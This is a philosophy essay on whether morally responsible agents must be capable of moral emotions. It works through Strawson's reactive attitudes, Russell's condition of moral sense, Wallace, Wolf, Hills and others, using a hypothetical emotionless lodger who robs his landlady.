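# Whether Responsible Agents Need Moral Emotions, and When They Might Not

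## The question and the terms it uses

An agent is morally responsible if it is a fit target for praise or blame. On almost every view, normal adults are morally responsible and infants and animals are not. Philosophers disagree about what explains the difference. Some think emotion is part of the explanation, because an agent that cannot feel guilt, resentment or concern for other people cannot properly understand moral reasons, and so cannot be fully responsible for what it does.

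In a hypothetical case, a lodger learns his landlady's bank details and over several months empties her savings account. He knows the rule against stealing and can recite the usual reasons for it. He reasons well enough to have hidden the withdrawals among her regular bills and foreseen how distressed she would be. But he feels nothing about any of this, and he has never felt guilty about anything. He seems to lack only the moral emotions. Is it fair to blame him?

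Blaming him can seem obviously justified, because he knew what he was doing, nobody forced him, and he would have stopped if the risk of arrest had been higher. But if he could never have seen the landlady's distress as a reason to leave her money alone, blaming him demands that he respond to something he cannot register. Most of the dispute is about whether his lack of feeling means that he could not have seen her distress as a reason.

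### Strawson on resentment and its limits

Much of the modern debate goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 British Academy lecture, *Freedom and Resentment*. Its official subject was determinism, the thesis that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, but Strawson approached it by describing how people ordinarily respond to one another. He pointed out that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt provokes a certain kind of resentment. Similarly, a benefit that someone meant for me prompts gratitude that a lucky side effect does not. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes. *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason 2013) describes them as attitudes that respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show. On Strawson's account, they rest on a demand that others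 show a reasonable degree of regard.

The attitudes differ in whose conduct and whose injury they concern. The landlady resents the lodger. Her neighbour, who has lost nothing, feels indignation on her behalf. An ordinary thief would in time feel guilt or remorse, which Strawson called self-reactive attitudes. He thought that, as general human capacities, these three kinds of attitude are present or absent together, and that anyone with one kind fully developed and no trace of the others would be "a moral idiot or a saint". He offered this as a commonplace and gave no evidence for it. The claim matters here because the lodger might well be furious if someone robbed him. If a person can be capable of resentment but not guilt, anyone who says that responsibility requires moral emotion has to say which emotions.

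"Moral sentiments" is the older name for emotions that respond to right and wrong conduct, such as guilt, remorse, resentment, indignation and gratitude. They include remorse at having broken a promise, but not fear of being sued for it. Strawson regretted that the phrase had gone out of fashion, and Russell (2011) uses his remark as the epigraph to *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility*. Strawson's reactive attitudes are a broader category, which includes hurt feelings and the love that two adults feel for each other. Some later philosophers think the category is too broad, and that losing resentment and guilt therefore need not mean losing affection or friendship.

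Strawson then asked what makes resentment subside, and found two sorts of plea. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" change how the victim sees the injury. Others may still demand regard from the agent, and it turns out that he showed it. "He's only a child" changes how the victim sees the agent. Gary Watson later called the first sort of plea an excuse and the second an exemption, and these labels are now standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. The lodger would have an excuse if he had moved the money by pressing the wrong button, and he would be exempt if he were four years old.

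People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards an exempt agent. They see him as someone to manage, treat, train or simply avoid. They may fight or negotiate with him, but they cannot quarrel or reason with him. The objective attitude still allows fear and pity, as well as precautions such as locks and restraining orders, so people could exempt the lodger from blame without trusting him with anyone's savings.

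Strawson's list of exempt agents included one "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense", by which he meant someone impervious to guilt and the other self-reactive attitudes. That describes the lodger exactly. Strawson gave little reason for the exemption in the lecture. He observed that seeing an agent in this light tends to inhibit resentment, but that is a fact about the people who feel the resentment. Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, complains that Strawson conflated abnormality with incapacity and left only scattered remarks about what capacities a responsible agent needs. The complaint seems right. Extraordinary generosity is also abnormal, and nobody thinks it exempts an agent from responsibility. Someone who wants to exempt the lodger has to show that an agent who cannot feel guilt therefore lacks some ability that blame presupposes.

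Strawson said that parents deal with children who are gradually becoming capable both of holding the moral attitudes and of being their proper objects. He paired these abilities without arguing that one depends on the other. Russell holds that being a responsible agent does require the ability to feel and understand moral sentiments, which he calls the condition of moral sense.

### Attributability and accountability

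"Responsible" has at least two senses in this literature, and the lodger may be responsible in one but not the other. Watson distinguished them in 1996. Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that an act is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, and that she is accountable for it if others may fairly sanction her for it.

The theft is attributable to the lodger because it came from his own priorities, after months of planning, and shows him to be greedy and callous. It would not have shown this if he had acted under hypnosis. Accountability also involves the landlady, who demands that he treat her decently and angrily blames him when he does not. This kind of blame can hurt, which on Watson's view is why it raises questions of fairness that merely describing someone's character does not. The claim that responsible agents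 need moral emotions is about accountability. If it is true, the lodger escapes this kind of blame, but it is still accurate to call him callous.

### Moral competence and responsiveness to reasons

A common view is that it is unfair to hold someone accountable if they lack moral competence, the ability to recognise moral considerations and respond to them. The standard illustration is a story that Susan Wolf published in 1987. JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, grows up modelling himself on his father, and as an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody coerces him, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, his answer is an emphatic yes. His acts are therefore fully attributable to him, yet Wolf doubted that he is responsible for them, because his upbringing left him unable to see that they are wrong. She compared this to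 the legal test of insanity, which is whether the accused could tell right from wrong.

Not everyone shares the intuition. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) gave each version of the story to 30 students, who rated JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 to 7. A JoJo with no stated upbringing averaged 5.8. The JoJo whom Wolf described, with his country now explicitly cut off from the outside world, averaged 4.77, and none of the 30 students judged him free of blame. A third JoJo, who had spent a year abroad watching leaders treat their subjects well, averaged 4.93, which did not differ significantly from the second. So a terrible upbringing lowered blame without removing it. This result counts against Wolf's assumption that people will see JoJo as not responsible. It is weaker evidence against her principle, since the students may never have accepted that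 JoJo *could not* know better. Faraci and Shoemaker say that their own classes resisted this point, and they insist that failing to know something is different from being unable to know it.

JoJo differs from the lodger in that nothing in Wolf's story suggests he is incapable of guilt. He might feel terrible about letting his father down. His problem is what he learned to value. An agent can therefore lack moral competence even if his emotions are normal, and someone can accept Wolf's verdict on JoJo without taking a view on whether responsibility requires feeling.

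John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza supplied a more general vocabulary in 1998. They call an agent reasons-responsive if it can recognise reasons (receptivity) and act on the reasons it recognises (reactivity). A smoker who sees that her cough is a reason to quit but lights another cigarette is receptive on that occasion but fails to react. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Fischer and Ravizza look for an intelligible pattern in the reasons an agent would accept, which must include some moral reasons. They do not require perfect receptivity. R. Jay Wallace's account, which Russell summarises, includes two similar powers, the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control one's conduct by them.

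The lodger mostly meets this standard. A higher risk of arrest would have stopped him, so he can recognise prudential reasons and act on them. It is harder to say whether he is receptive to moral reasons, because he can name them but may not understand them. Philosophers use the term "moral understanding" for grasping why something is wrong, as opposed to only knowing that it is. Suppose one child says that hitting is wrong because the teacher said so, and another says that it is wrong because it hurts. Both are right that hitting is wrong, but only the second is likely to work out unaided that pinching is wrong too.

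### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for exempting the lodger takes four lines.

1. Accountability requires moral competence.
2. Moral competence requires moral understanding.
3. Moral understanding requires a capacity for moral sentiments.
4. So an agent without a capacity for moral sentiments is not accountable.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the fourth line, the conclusion, has to reject at least one of the first three. The conclusion is a strong requirement because it allows no exceptions.

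Two arguments support premise (1). The first is that it seems unreasonable to expect people to heed considerations they cannot recognise, and so unfair to make them suffer for failing. The second, which Watson pressed in 1987, is that resentment addresses a demand to someone, and a demand has little point if that person cannot understand it. In the dispute over this premise, Dana Nelkin argues that agents without moral understanding are not blameworthy, while others hold that accountability needs no moral competence at all.

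Premise (2) seems nearly trivial apart from the question of how much understanding competence requires. Perhaps a reliable grasp of the rules is enough. A man who accurately identifies lies and never tells one, but has no idea why lying is wrong, seems competent in some sense. Disputes about the nature of moral understanding are partly about whether that sense of competence is the one that matters for blame.

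Premise (3) introduces emotion, and most of the controversy is about it. Russell defends a claim close to it, the condition of moral sense. Studies of psychopathy, autism and brain injury are also relevant, because they involve people in whom feeling or moral judgement may be impaired without the other. Philosophers who favour a weaker requirement still hold that responsible agents need moral sentiments, but allow specified exceptions.

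The word "requires" makes premise (3) false if feeling is only the usual way humans come to moral understanding. The conclusion would then fail for any agent that reaches that understanding another way. Similarly, most pedestrians learn by sight that the traffic has stopped, but a blind pedestrian can learn it from the sound of the crossing signal. The distinction is especially important for an artificial system without emotions, since what holds for human beings may not hold for it.

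The conclusion can also be reached without premise (3). Moral competence includes responding to moral considerations as well as recognising them, and someone might hold that emotion is what moves people to respond. On that view, the lodger could understand why theft is wrong and still lack moral competence, because the understanding would never move him. A defender of the emotional requirement should say whether emotion is needed for recognising moral considerations or for responding to them, since evidence about motivation may not settle anything about understanding.

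### Having a capacity and using it

Premise (3) concerns what an agent is able to feel, not what the agent feels at the moment of acting. Suppose a nurse who is normally uneasy about lying tells a lie at the end of a twenty-hour shift and feels nothing. She is not a counterexample, because she is still able to feel guilt, much as someone asleep is still able to speak French. She also still understands why the lie was wrong, just as a person who knows what a burn feels like can see why she should keep a toddler away from the stove without being burned again.

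Requiring the agent to feel something on each occasion would have absurd results. A hired killer who had trained himself to be calm at work would escape blame because of his training, and wrongs done with the least feeling would be the most excusable. Russell makes a similar distinction about people who blame others, separating a general liability to resentment from particular episodes of it. Strawson likewise wrote of capacities and "pronenesses".

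A counterexample would have to be an accountable agent who *cannot* feel moral sentiments on any occasion. Such agents are hard to identify because repeated absence of feeling is evidence of incapacity but not proof. Premise (3) also leaves unclear whether having had the capacity in the past is enough. For example, an adult who felt guilt for forty years and then lost the ability may keep the understanding she gained from feeling it.

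### The idealised psychopath

Philosophers usually avoid the problem of identification by stipulating the agent they need. This idealised psychopath reasons well and knows what other people call right and wrong, but he cannot see anyone else's interests as reasons to act. People diagnosed with psychopathy may differ from him a great deal. Some may feel a little guilt, for example, or care about a few particular people. Clinical findings cannot refute the stipulation, but they can show that few or no real people fit it.

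The lodger and the idealised psychopath are easy to confuse. The lodger is described only by what he does not feel, whereas the idealised psychopath cannot recognise other people's interests as reasons. Anyone who concludes that the lodger cannot recognise them either, because he has never felt guilt, has already assumed that recognising moral reasons requires feeling.

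## Russell's argument that responsible agents must be capable of moral feeling

Paul Russell argues that recognising moral reasons requires feeling, or at least that people who cannot feel do it badly. In *Responsibility and the Condition of Moral Sense* (2004), he holds that someone like the lodger is less sensitive to moral considerations than other people, and less motivated by those he does notice. Russell's opponents agree with Strawson that blame is a matter of sentiment, but think an agent can be a fair target of blame without having any moral sentiments itself.

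### Wallace's division of labour

Strawson left it unclear which abilities make someone a proper target of blame, and communities can get this wrong. If a town is furious with an old man with dementia for leaving a shop in a coat he hasn't paid for, it holds him responsible even though he isn't. Philosophers who liked Strawson's picture of blame therefore added an account of the abilities required, which they mostly took to be abilities to reason. Russell calls the resulting views reason-sentiment theories.

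R. Jay Wallace published one of the most influential accounts of moral responsibility in 1994. He argues that holding someone responsible means holding them to moral expectations that one accepts, which involves being susceptible to resentment, indignation or guilt when someone violates those expectations. Wallace doesn't require the emotion every time. A magistrate may feel nothing as she sentences a shoplifter and still hold him responsible, if she believes that indignation would be appropriate. But Wallace thinks that blame with no connection to these emotions would be superficial, a bit like marking an exam answer wrong.

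Wallace's account of being responsible is quite different. He holds that a responsible agent has reflective self-control, meaning the powers to grasp moral reasons and to act on them. *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility* explains that Wallace identifies these powers by asking when it is fair to hold someone to moral expectations. It is unfair to hold a toddler to them, for example, because a toddler has neither power. This half of the theory is Kantian, and neither power involves emotion.

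An agent could therefore be a fair target of blame but unable to blame anyone, including himself. Wallace accepts this and gives Mr Spock from *Star Trek* as an example. Russell finds this puzzling, but it isn't obviously an objection, since a person can be fit to stand trial but not to serve on a jury. Russell's case rests on the further claim that an agent who cannot blame will have weaker versions of the two powers Wallace requires.

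### The symmetry condition

Russell's conclusion follows from two claims.

1. A responsible agent must be able to hold itself and others responsible.
2. Holding anyone responsible requires a capacity for moral sentiments.
3. So a responsible agent must be able to feel and understand moral sentiments.

Claim (1) is the symmetry condition, and (3) is the condition of moral sense. Wallace accepts something close to (2), so he would have to accept (3) if Russell could establish (1). Someone who thinks blame is purely a judgement can accept (1) and reject (3).

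In a footnote, Russell says that symmetry should hold even on a purely intellectual account of blame, because anyone who can't effectively praise and blame himself has a shallow understanding of morality. This seems to make it easier to deny that responsible agents need moral sense. An accountant might review her own conduct each December as coolly as she reviews a client's books, conclude that she treated a colleague unfairly, and put it right. She would have held herself responsible in some sense, and this description includes no guilt. To rule her out, Russell needs to show that feeling does something that a cool review cannot.

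John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had already required something like symmetry in 1998, but for a different reason. Suppose a neuroscientist secretly gives a woman new dispositions that respond well to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza think she isn't responsible for what she then does, because the dispositions aren't her own. People come to own their dispositions by "taking responsibility" for them, normally in childhood. A child first learns that her choices have effects. She then comes to see herself as a fair target of other people's reactive attitudes for how she makes those choices. Both beliefs must be appropriately based on her evidence, so implanting them in the woman too wouldn't make the dispositions her own.

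Russell objects that Fischer and Ravizza never say what makes the process appropriate. Critics who think determinism rules out responsibility will add that ordinary children have no ultimate control over how their dispositions form either. Alfred Mele raised another difficulty with the case of Phil, which Fischer and Ravizza (2000) discuss in *Replies*. Phil is a committed determinist who has come to think of moral responsibility as "a very useful myth". It would be strange if he could escape responsibility for his unpaid rent by adopting a philosophical theory. Russell's condition avoids this problem, because Phil can presumably still feel guilt even if he thinks guilt is never warranted.

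Russell reads Fischer and Ravizza as requiring moral sense for ownership, but the steps he describes require only beliefs. The lodger might feel nothing yet sincerely believe that other people may fairly be angry with him, much as a footballer accepts a yellow card as part of the game. The appeal to ownership therefore gives little support to the view that responsible agents must be capable of moral feeling. Russell's own reason for requiring moral sense is that it affects how well an agent recognises moral reasons and acts on them, a claim Fischer and Ravizza do not make.

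### Jill, and a woman who resembles her

Russell supports this with a comparison to fear, which he credits to Strawson. His example is Jill, who is intelligent but can never feel fear. She can identify dangerous things, talk about them and predict how other people will react to them. But fear draws most people's attention to a loose stair carpet or a dog off its lead, and nothing does this for Jill. Russell concludes that she is limited in her ability to recognise and respond to danger. He adds that other people can still persuade her to avoid danger without appealing to fear. If she loves running, for example, she has a good reason not to break her leg.

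A real woman, known to researchers as SM, comes close to Jill. A rare genetic disease destroyed the amygdala, a structure important for fear, on both sides of her brain. For *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Justin Feinstein, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues took her to an exotic pet shop and a haunted house, and showed her frightening films. None of this frightened her. She had always told them that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them, but in the shop she held one for over three minutes. She also asked 15 times to touch the bigger, more dangerous ones, although an employee kept telling her that they might bite, and said she was curious. A man in a park had once held a knife to her throat. She walked home afterwards, and walked past the same park the next day.

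This is roughly what Russell would predict. SM knew that the snakes were dangerous and could say so, but knowing it did little to stop her reaching for them. But she is only one person, and her behaviour may have other causes, since the amygdala does more than produce fear. She also lived in a dangerous area, which makes it hard to tell how many of the threats in her life were due to her fearlessness. And she had reached her forties and raised children, so she must have been able to deal with many ordinary dangers.

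Two other experiments complicate the comparison. Adolphs and colleagues (2005), in *A Mechanism for Impaired Fear Recognition after Amygdala Damage*, found that SM was bad at recognising fear in photographs of faces because she did not look at the eyes. When they told her to look at the eyes, she did as well as anyone else, though she lapsed once they stopped reminding her. An instruction could therefore do the work of directing her attention, at least for a while. (The task was to recognise other people's fear, which is not the same as recognising danger.)

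Later, Feinstein and colleagues (2013), in *Fear and Panic in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Damage*, asked SM and two similar patients to inhale a gas mixture containing 35% carbon dioxide. All three panicked. So SM could feel fear, even though snakes and a knife had not frightened her. She therefore isn't a true case of Jill, who cannot feel fear in any circumstances. Likewise, someone may be capable of guilt even if nothing so far has made him feel guilty.

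### Jack, who has no moral sentiments

Jack relates to morality as Jill relates to danger. He is intelligent and can recognise moral norms, follow them and foresee what will happen if he breaks them. But he feels nothing about violations. An ordinary person who is blamed may think the blame unfair, or may accept it and feel guilty. Russell says that Jack can neither accept nor reject other people's reactive attitudes, because he has no such attitudes himself and can only parrot or fake them.

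This is partly an exaggeration. If someone accuses Jack of taking money he never touched, he can surely reply that the accusation is false. But when an accusation is true, he can't come to share the accuser's indignation. Russell thinks this excludes Jack from a large part of moral life, and that it is unfair to reason with him as if it made no difference.

Russell gives several reasons why it does make a difference. One is that children normally learn moral norms while learning to understand the anger and hurt that follow when someone breaks them. Russell cites the psychologist William Damon, who thinks that shame and guilt draw children's attention to moral events and motivate them to learn. Jack has to learn some other way, and Russell says that this must both limit and alter his grasp of morality. It would certainly alter his grasp, but it is less clear that it must limit it. Adults who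 learn a language from a grammar book usually end up worse at it than native speakers, but some become fluent. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent who developed normally and lost the capacity for guilt at fifty.

Feeling also helps people notice what matters. Someone who makes a joke at work may feel uncomfortable when a colleague goes quiet, and only then realise that the joke was about her divorce. Jack would have to notice the silence and work out what it meant. Other methods can substitute for feeling, as when pilots use a checklist, rather than relying on nervousness, to notice that the flaps are in the wrong position. But checklists only cover problems that someone has foreseen, and many moral problems are ones nobody expected, so feeling is probably very useful. To show that it is necessary, Russell would have to rule out every other way of noticing, including a deliberate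 habit of asking how each action will affect people.

Russell's most fully developed contrast is between external and internal sanctions. Jack can care about punishment, and about other people's anger to the extent that it affects how they treat him, but he has no conscience to make him feel guilty. If he were certain he would never be caught, he would have no obvious motive to leave the savings account alone, whereas most lodgers would still feel terrible about emptying it. But affection can restrain people too. Another lodger who is incapable of guilt might leave the money alone because he is fond of his landlady and hates to see her upset. Russell himself says that a lack of moral sense does not by itself make someone a psychopath.

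Russell also says that guilt is more than an unpleasant feeling people want to avoid. Blame particularly troubles someone who accepts it, because she endorses the norm she has broken. This seems true, but it suggests that the endorsement explains the guilt, so perhaps a person could endorse the norm without feeling guilty.

Finally, Russell describes moral sense as a "feedback-loop". For example, a father snaps at his daughter, feels guilty when he sees her face, and is gentler the next evening. Jack could get the same information if his daughter told him that he had upset her. Whether he used it would depend on whether he wanted to treat her better, which raises the question about motives again. Guilt is hard, though not impossible, to replace because people feel it involuntarily, even when nobody complains.

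These considerations all concern the effects of feeling, which something else might in principle produce. But Russell also claims that fully appreciating a moral norm consists in being able to apply it to one's own and other people's conduct, and having the fitting feelings when someone breaks it. If he is right, nothing could replace feeling in full appreciation. Wallace could accept this as a definition of "fully" and ask why accountability needs full appreciation. It may be unfair to blame people for ignoring considerations they cannot recognise, but it doesn't follow that it is unfair to blame people who recognise them without emotion.

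### How much responsibility Jack loses

Russell argues that a responsible agent must be capable of moral feeling, but his conclusion about Jack is more cautious than this requirement suggests. He describes Jack's abilities as limited and impaired, and concludes that it is unfair to treat such people as if they were "fully responsible". He also says it would be a mistake to class Jack with animals and infants, because Jack understands rules and expectations. His argument therefore supports a partial loss of responsibility, rather than the complete exemption that Strawson gave to people wholly lacking in moral sense.

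Even a partial loss of responsibility may not apply to everything Jack does. A man with poor hearing has an excuse for missing a whispered request, but not for ignoring a shouted one. Jack may likewise have some excuse for not noticing that his joke was cruel, but emptying someone's savings account is a much more obvious wrong. If he knows that it is wrong, can explain that it will leave the owner distressed and poor, and is able to stop himself, his weak sensitivity seems to give him little excuse. Russell could reply that Jack has fewer motives for restraint, but the same is true of an ordinary thief who dislikes his victim.

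The comparison with Jill raises the same doubt. Suppose she takes a friend's toddler along a cliff path, ignores a warning sign, and the child falls. Her friend is unlikely to accept "I don't feel fear" as an excuse, because Jill knew that and should have taken more care. In Russell's defence, Jill presumably cares about the child, which gives her a reason to make up for her lack of fear, while Jack may have no such reason to make up for his lack of moral feeling.

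Ishtiyaque Haji denied that emotional incapacity reduces culpability at all. Haji (2003), in *The Emotional Depravity of Psychopaths and Culpability*, considers psychopaths who believe that they are doing wrong and do it anyway, and argues that their emotional impairment leaves them with all the control that blameworthiness requires. In a passage that Russell quotes, Haji says that people can be unable to hold themselves or others responsible without failing any requirement of freedom, knowledge or authenticity. (Authenticity here means roughly that a person's values are his own.)

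Haji still thinks that other people should go easier on such agents, perhaps much easier, and uses the effects of coercion to explain why. A clerk who falsifies a record because a blackmailer threatens to ruin him controls what he does, but his manager may well treat him more gently than a clerk who did it for money. Haji and Russell could therefore recommend similar leniency towards Jack. They disagree about whether Jack is less culpable, largely because they disagree about what he needs to know. Haji requires him to believe that the act is wrong, and Jack can believe that. Russell thinks such a belief can be too shallow to support full responsibility. By 2010 Haji had moved a long way towards Russell's view, arguing that emotional insensitivity impairs ethical perception and can therefore reduce or even remove culpability.

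### Whether reasons can move someone without feeling

Christopher Bennett is more sympathetic to Russell than Haji was in 2003. In *Russell on Naturalism and Practical Reason* (2021), he agrees that people need emotion to be sensitive to some kinds of reason. But Russell also says that people need emotion to be motivated by those reasons, and Bennett objects that this conflicts with other things Russell believes.

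Russell's view of motivation comes from David Hume, who held that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can only direct desires and passions that are already there. Christine Korsgaard argued against this in 1986, claiming that seeing that she has a reason to do something can be enough to move a rational person. Russell replied that Korsgaard had not explained how seeing a reason could make a body move. Humeans can explain this because they hold that reasons get their force from what the person already wants.

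Bennett points out that Russell also thinks people can stop feeling an emotion once they see that nothing warrants it. Suppose a woman is terrified of a snake in her garden until she realises it is made of rubber. Something must have ended her fear, and the natural candidate is her new belief. If a belief can change what someone feels and wants, Bennett argues, then Russell has lost his reason for thinking that reasoning is powerless without a prior passion. Bennett also thinks Russell's demand for a mechanism confuses explanation by reasons with explanation by law-like causes.

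If Bennett and Korsgaard are right about motivation, Jack could leave the savings account alone simply because he saw that the landlady's distress counted against taking the money. He wouldn't need guilt to move him. He might still need some emotion to see that it counted, since Bennett agrees with Russell about sensitivity.

In his reply, Russell (2021, *The Limits of Free Will*) says that Humeans can readily accept that reasoning influences action by changing emotions. Hume thought so himself. Russell adds, referring back to his 2004 paper, that emotion also influences reasoning by making some considerations salient. The rubber snake example is therefore no great problem for him. The woman's new belief that the snake is rubber ends her fear, but only because she was afraid of being bitten.

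Russell still thinks that Korsgaard owes an explanation. In his analogy, flames ignite things because they are hot. If someone claims that cold flames can ignite things too, it is reasonable to ask how, and saying that they wouldn't be flames otherwise doesn't answer the question. Russell thinks that reasons unconnected to anything the agent already cares about are like cold flames. He replies to Bennett's point about two kinds of explanation by saying that he is asking how they are related, not confusing them.

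This reply seems to clear Russell of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that motivation requires *moral* sentiments. Russell explicitly allows that reasons of Korsgaard's kind might exist and might move people. He also quotes Bernard Williams, whose list of a person's existing motivations includes personal loyalties and long-term projects as well as patterns of emotional reaction. A woman who never felt guilt but had made it her project to treat people fairly would already have such a motive. So even if Hume was right that every agent needs some prior motivation, that motivation need not be guilt or indignation.

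### Russell's later versions

In 2011 Russell restated the symmetry condition while answering Angela Smith, who distinguishes being culpable from being someone others may appropriately blame. For example, someone may judge that a neighbour treats his wife inconsiderately, but think that it isn't their place to resent it. In *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility*, Russell replies by describing a world in which people are often culpable but nobody can appropriately blame anyone, and he doubts that these people would really be responsible. Even if that doubt is justified, it shows only that responsibility requires somebody who can blame, whereas the symmetry condition requires that every responsible agent can.

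To get from one to the other, Russell again argues that agents without reactive attitudes would have only a thin appreciation of moral reasons. He now questions whether human moral capacities, "as we actually find them", would survive losing these attitudes undamaged. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how human beings work, so it leaves open whether some other kind of agent could do without the attitudes.

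Two years later, in *Responsibility, Naturalism, and “The Morality System”*, Russell (2013) argued for a broader view of which emotions count. Wallace had focused on resentment, indignation and guilt because they are tied to obligations and their violation. Russell thinks this leaves out too much of ethical life, including most of the moral responses of shame cultures. He includes gratitude, admiration and some kinds of shame, and defines the class as emotional responses to the weight a person gives to ethical considerations. One of his examples is Joseph Conrad's Lord Jim, who on Russell's reading is ashamed that he failed to act heroically, although he violated no obligation. Love and friendly feeling don't count because they are not responses to anyone's ethical qualities.

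This presumably makes the condition of moral sense easier to meet, though Russell doesn't discuss the effect. Someone who could never feel guilt might still meet the condition if he could feel ashamed of being a coward or admire a stranger's generosity. Shame about a nonmoral trait, such as having thin arms, would not be enough.

In 2021, Russell still counted the reactive attitudes as a crucial part of normative competence, but he also wrote that an agent who understands ethical considerations but doesn't care about them need not be irrational. So a thief who is capable of guilt but gives his victim's distress no weight may be fully responsible for the theft. The lodger is a harder case because he may be unable to care about his landlady.

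## What moral understanding consists of and what emotion might add to it

The lodger who feels nothing about robbing his landlady can still say that theft is wrong and give the usual reasons. According to premise (3), he cannot really understand those reasons unless he is capable of moral sentiments. Whether that is true depends on what understanding is. Philosophers disagree about that and about which emotional capacity he would need.

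### Knowing, taking someone's word, and understanding

People can know that something is wrong because someone reliable told them, but relying on other people's word seems odder in ethics than elsewhere. A tourist can take a stranger's word for the way to the station, but it would be strange if she asked him whether she ought to visit her dying father and simply adopted his answer. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Kenneth Boyd quotes Robert Hopkins's view that she could gain knowledge this way, but that some other norm may prohibit settling for it. In *Moral Testimony*, Alison Hills (2013) discusses one possible norm, that people should get and use their own moral understanding.

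Hills had earlier given the example of Mary, who has thought hard about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If Mary is right and Eleanor believes her, Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong and, in a sense, why. But she has no idea what to say about fish, or about animals kept in better conditions. Hills concludes that Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong without understanding why.

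In 2009 Hills listed the abilities that she thinks Eleanor lacks. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, quotes the list, which comes to this. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain why in her own words;
3. conclude that it is wrong from the facts that make it wrong;
4. draw the right conclusion from the facts of a similar case;
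5. pick out the right explanation when told that the act is wrong;
6. do the same for a similar case.

Hills thinks that each ability is necessary and suspects that together they are enough, though she allows that understanding might require others.

None of the six abilities is an emotion. The lodger could explain that the landlady needed the money for her heating and never agreed to part with it. He could work out that emptying her safe would be wrong for the same reason, and that asking for his deposit back would not be wrong. Someone who knew only his answers might never discover that he felt nothing. People without moral feelings may never acquire these abilities, or may make mistakes in harder cases, but we would have to learn that by studying them, because it doesn't follow from Hills's definition.

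Paulina Sliwa thinks that understanding why an act is wrong just means knowing enough about why it is wrong. Eleanor knows less than Mary, but she could learn the rest in a few weeks of conversation. Sliwa also denies that understanding requires the ability to explain. She describes Julie, who is kind and honest and reliably sees what to do, but when asked for a reason says only "it's just the right thing to do." Julie seems to understand a good deal about morality. The lodger may be her opposite, able to discuss reasons fluently but slow to notice them unless someone asks. If so, good answers to Hills's questions wouldn't prove that he understands.

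In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa also objects that Hills leaves out first-hand experience. Her example is George Orwell's account of an execution in Burma. Orwell watched the prisoner step around a puddle on his way to the gallows, and only then realised what it meant to kill a healthy, conscious man. Sliwa says this was more like seeing something than reasoning to a conclusion. Orwell was presumably also moved, but Sliwa's account doesn't make feeling necessary. She thinks people can also reach moral understanding through testimony, and many people understand the case against hanging without having watched one.

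### Accounts that make feeling part of understanding

Laura Callahan argues that moral understanding includes engaging emotionally with moral reasons and being motivated by them. Vanello (2025), in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, lists her with several philosophers who give feeling and motivation a larger place than Hills does but agree with Hills about the cognitive part. Callahan uses her account to explain what is wrong with moral deference. Slome (2021) disputes that explanation in *Moral Testimony and Re-Conceived Understanding*.

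Suppose a woman tells her husband that his jokes about her weight are cruel. He believes her and can repeat her reasons, but he still finds the jokes funny and feels no inclination to stop. She might naturally say, "You don't really understand, do you?", which supports Callahan. But she might equally well tell a friend later, "He understood perfectly and he didn't care." People often say this when blaming someone, so the ordinary use of "understand" doesn't favour the richer conception where blame is concerned.

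If feeling is part of understanding by definition, premise (3) becomes much easier to defend, but premise (2), that moral competence requires moral understanding, becomes harder. Callahan's conception may well describe what a good person has and what someone who merely defers lacks, but this leaves open whether people need all of it before anyone can fairly blame them.

Sarah McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, gives feeling a more modest role. She discusses Maria von Herbert, who studied Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy and wrote to him that "a vast emptiness extends inside me". McGrath stipulates that Maria knows what morality requires and why, though nothing seems to her to matter. McGrath thinks Maria lacks something epistemic as well as emotional, because feelings normally draw people's attention to what is morally significant and help them classify it. But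 she compares feeling to sight, which is not the only way to learn what colour something is. Someone can learn from a text message that a friend is wearing a blue shirt, and people can likewise make justified moral judgements while feeling nothing.

McGrath applies the same point to an argument by James Hutton. Fred, a utilitarian who believes that slavery could be justified if it produced enough happiness, watches the television series *Roots* and changes his mind. Barney, who cannot feel emotion, also watches it but does not change his mind. Hutton infers that Fred's new belief rests on his emotional experience. McGrath can accept this about Fred, but she denies that every such belief must have the same basis. Since Barney is fictional, his case is no evidence that a real viewer without emotions would respond the same way. Such a viewer might notice that a family had been sold apart and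 conclude that his theory had left something out.

Antony Duff made a more radical claim in 1977: the psychopath cannot grasp the nature of his own acts, which is a worse failure than grasping them but not seeing that they are wrong. The lodger knows that he is moving money from one account to another, but he may not understand that he is betraying someone who trusted him, even if he can say the words. Duff's claim recalls the traditional legal test of insanity, which, according to the chapter *Legal Responsibility*, depends on whether the accused knew the "nature and quality" of his act as well as whether he knew it was wrong.

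Historians seem to understand why men once fought duels over insults, though few of them care about honour in that way, so understanding what an act means doesn't require sharing the values that give it its meaning. A defender of Duff can reply that historians care about *something*, perhaps their own reputations, and can use that to understand what others value. Someone who had never cared about anything beyond his immediate wants couldn't do this. The reply is attractive, but it makes caring the important capacity and gives no reason to think that the historian, or the lodger, needs to be capable of guilt.

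### Which emotional capacity?

Guilt seems to come too late to be a source of moral understanding. A driver who feels guilty about leaving the scene of an accident already thinks that she did wrong. Similarly, someone whose resentment is more than anger at being hurt already thinks that the other person did wrong. These emotions may deepen an understanding that someone already has, and a child may learn from feeling guilty, but they don't explain how people first come to see the injury an act would cause as a reason not to do it.

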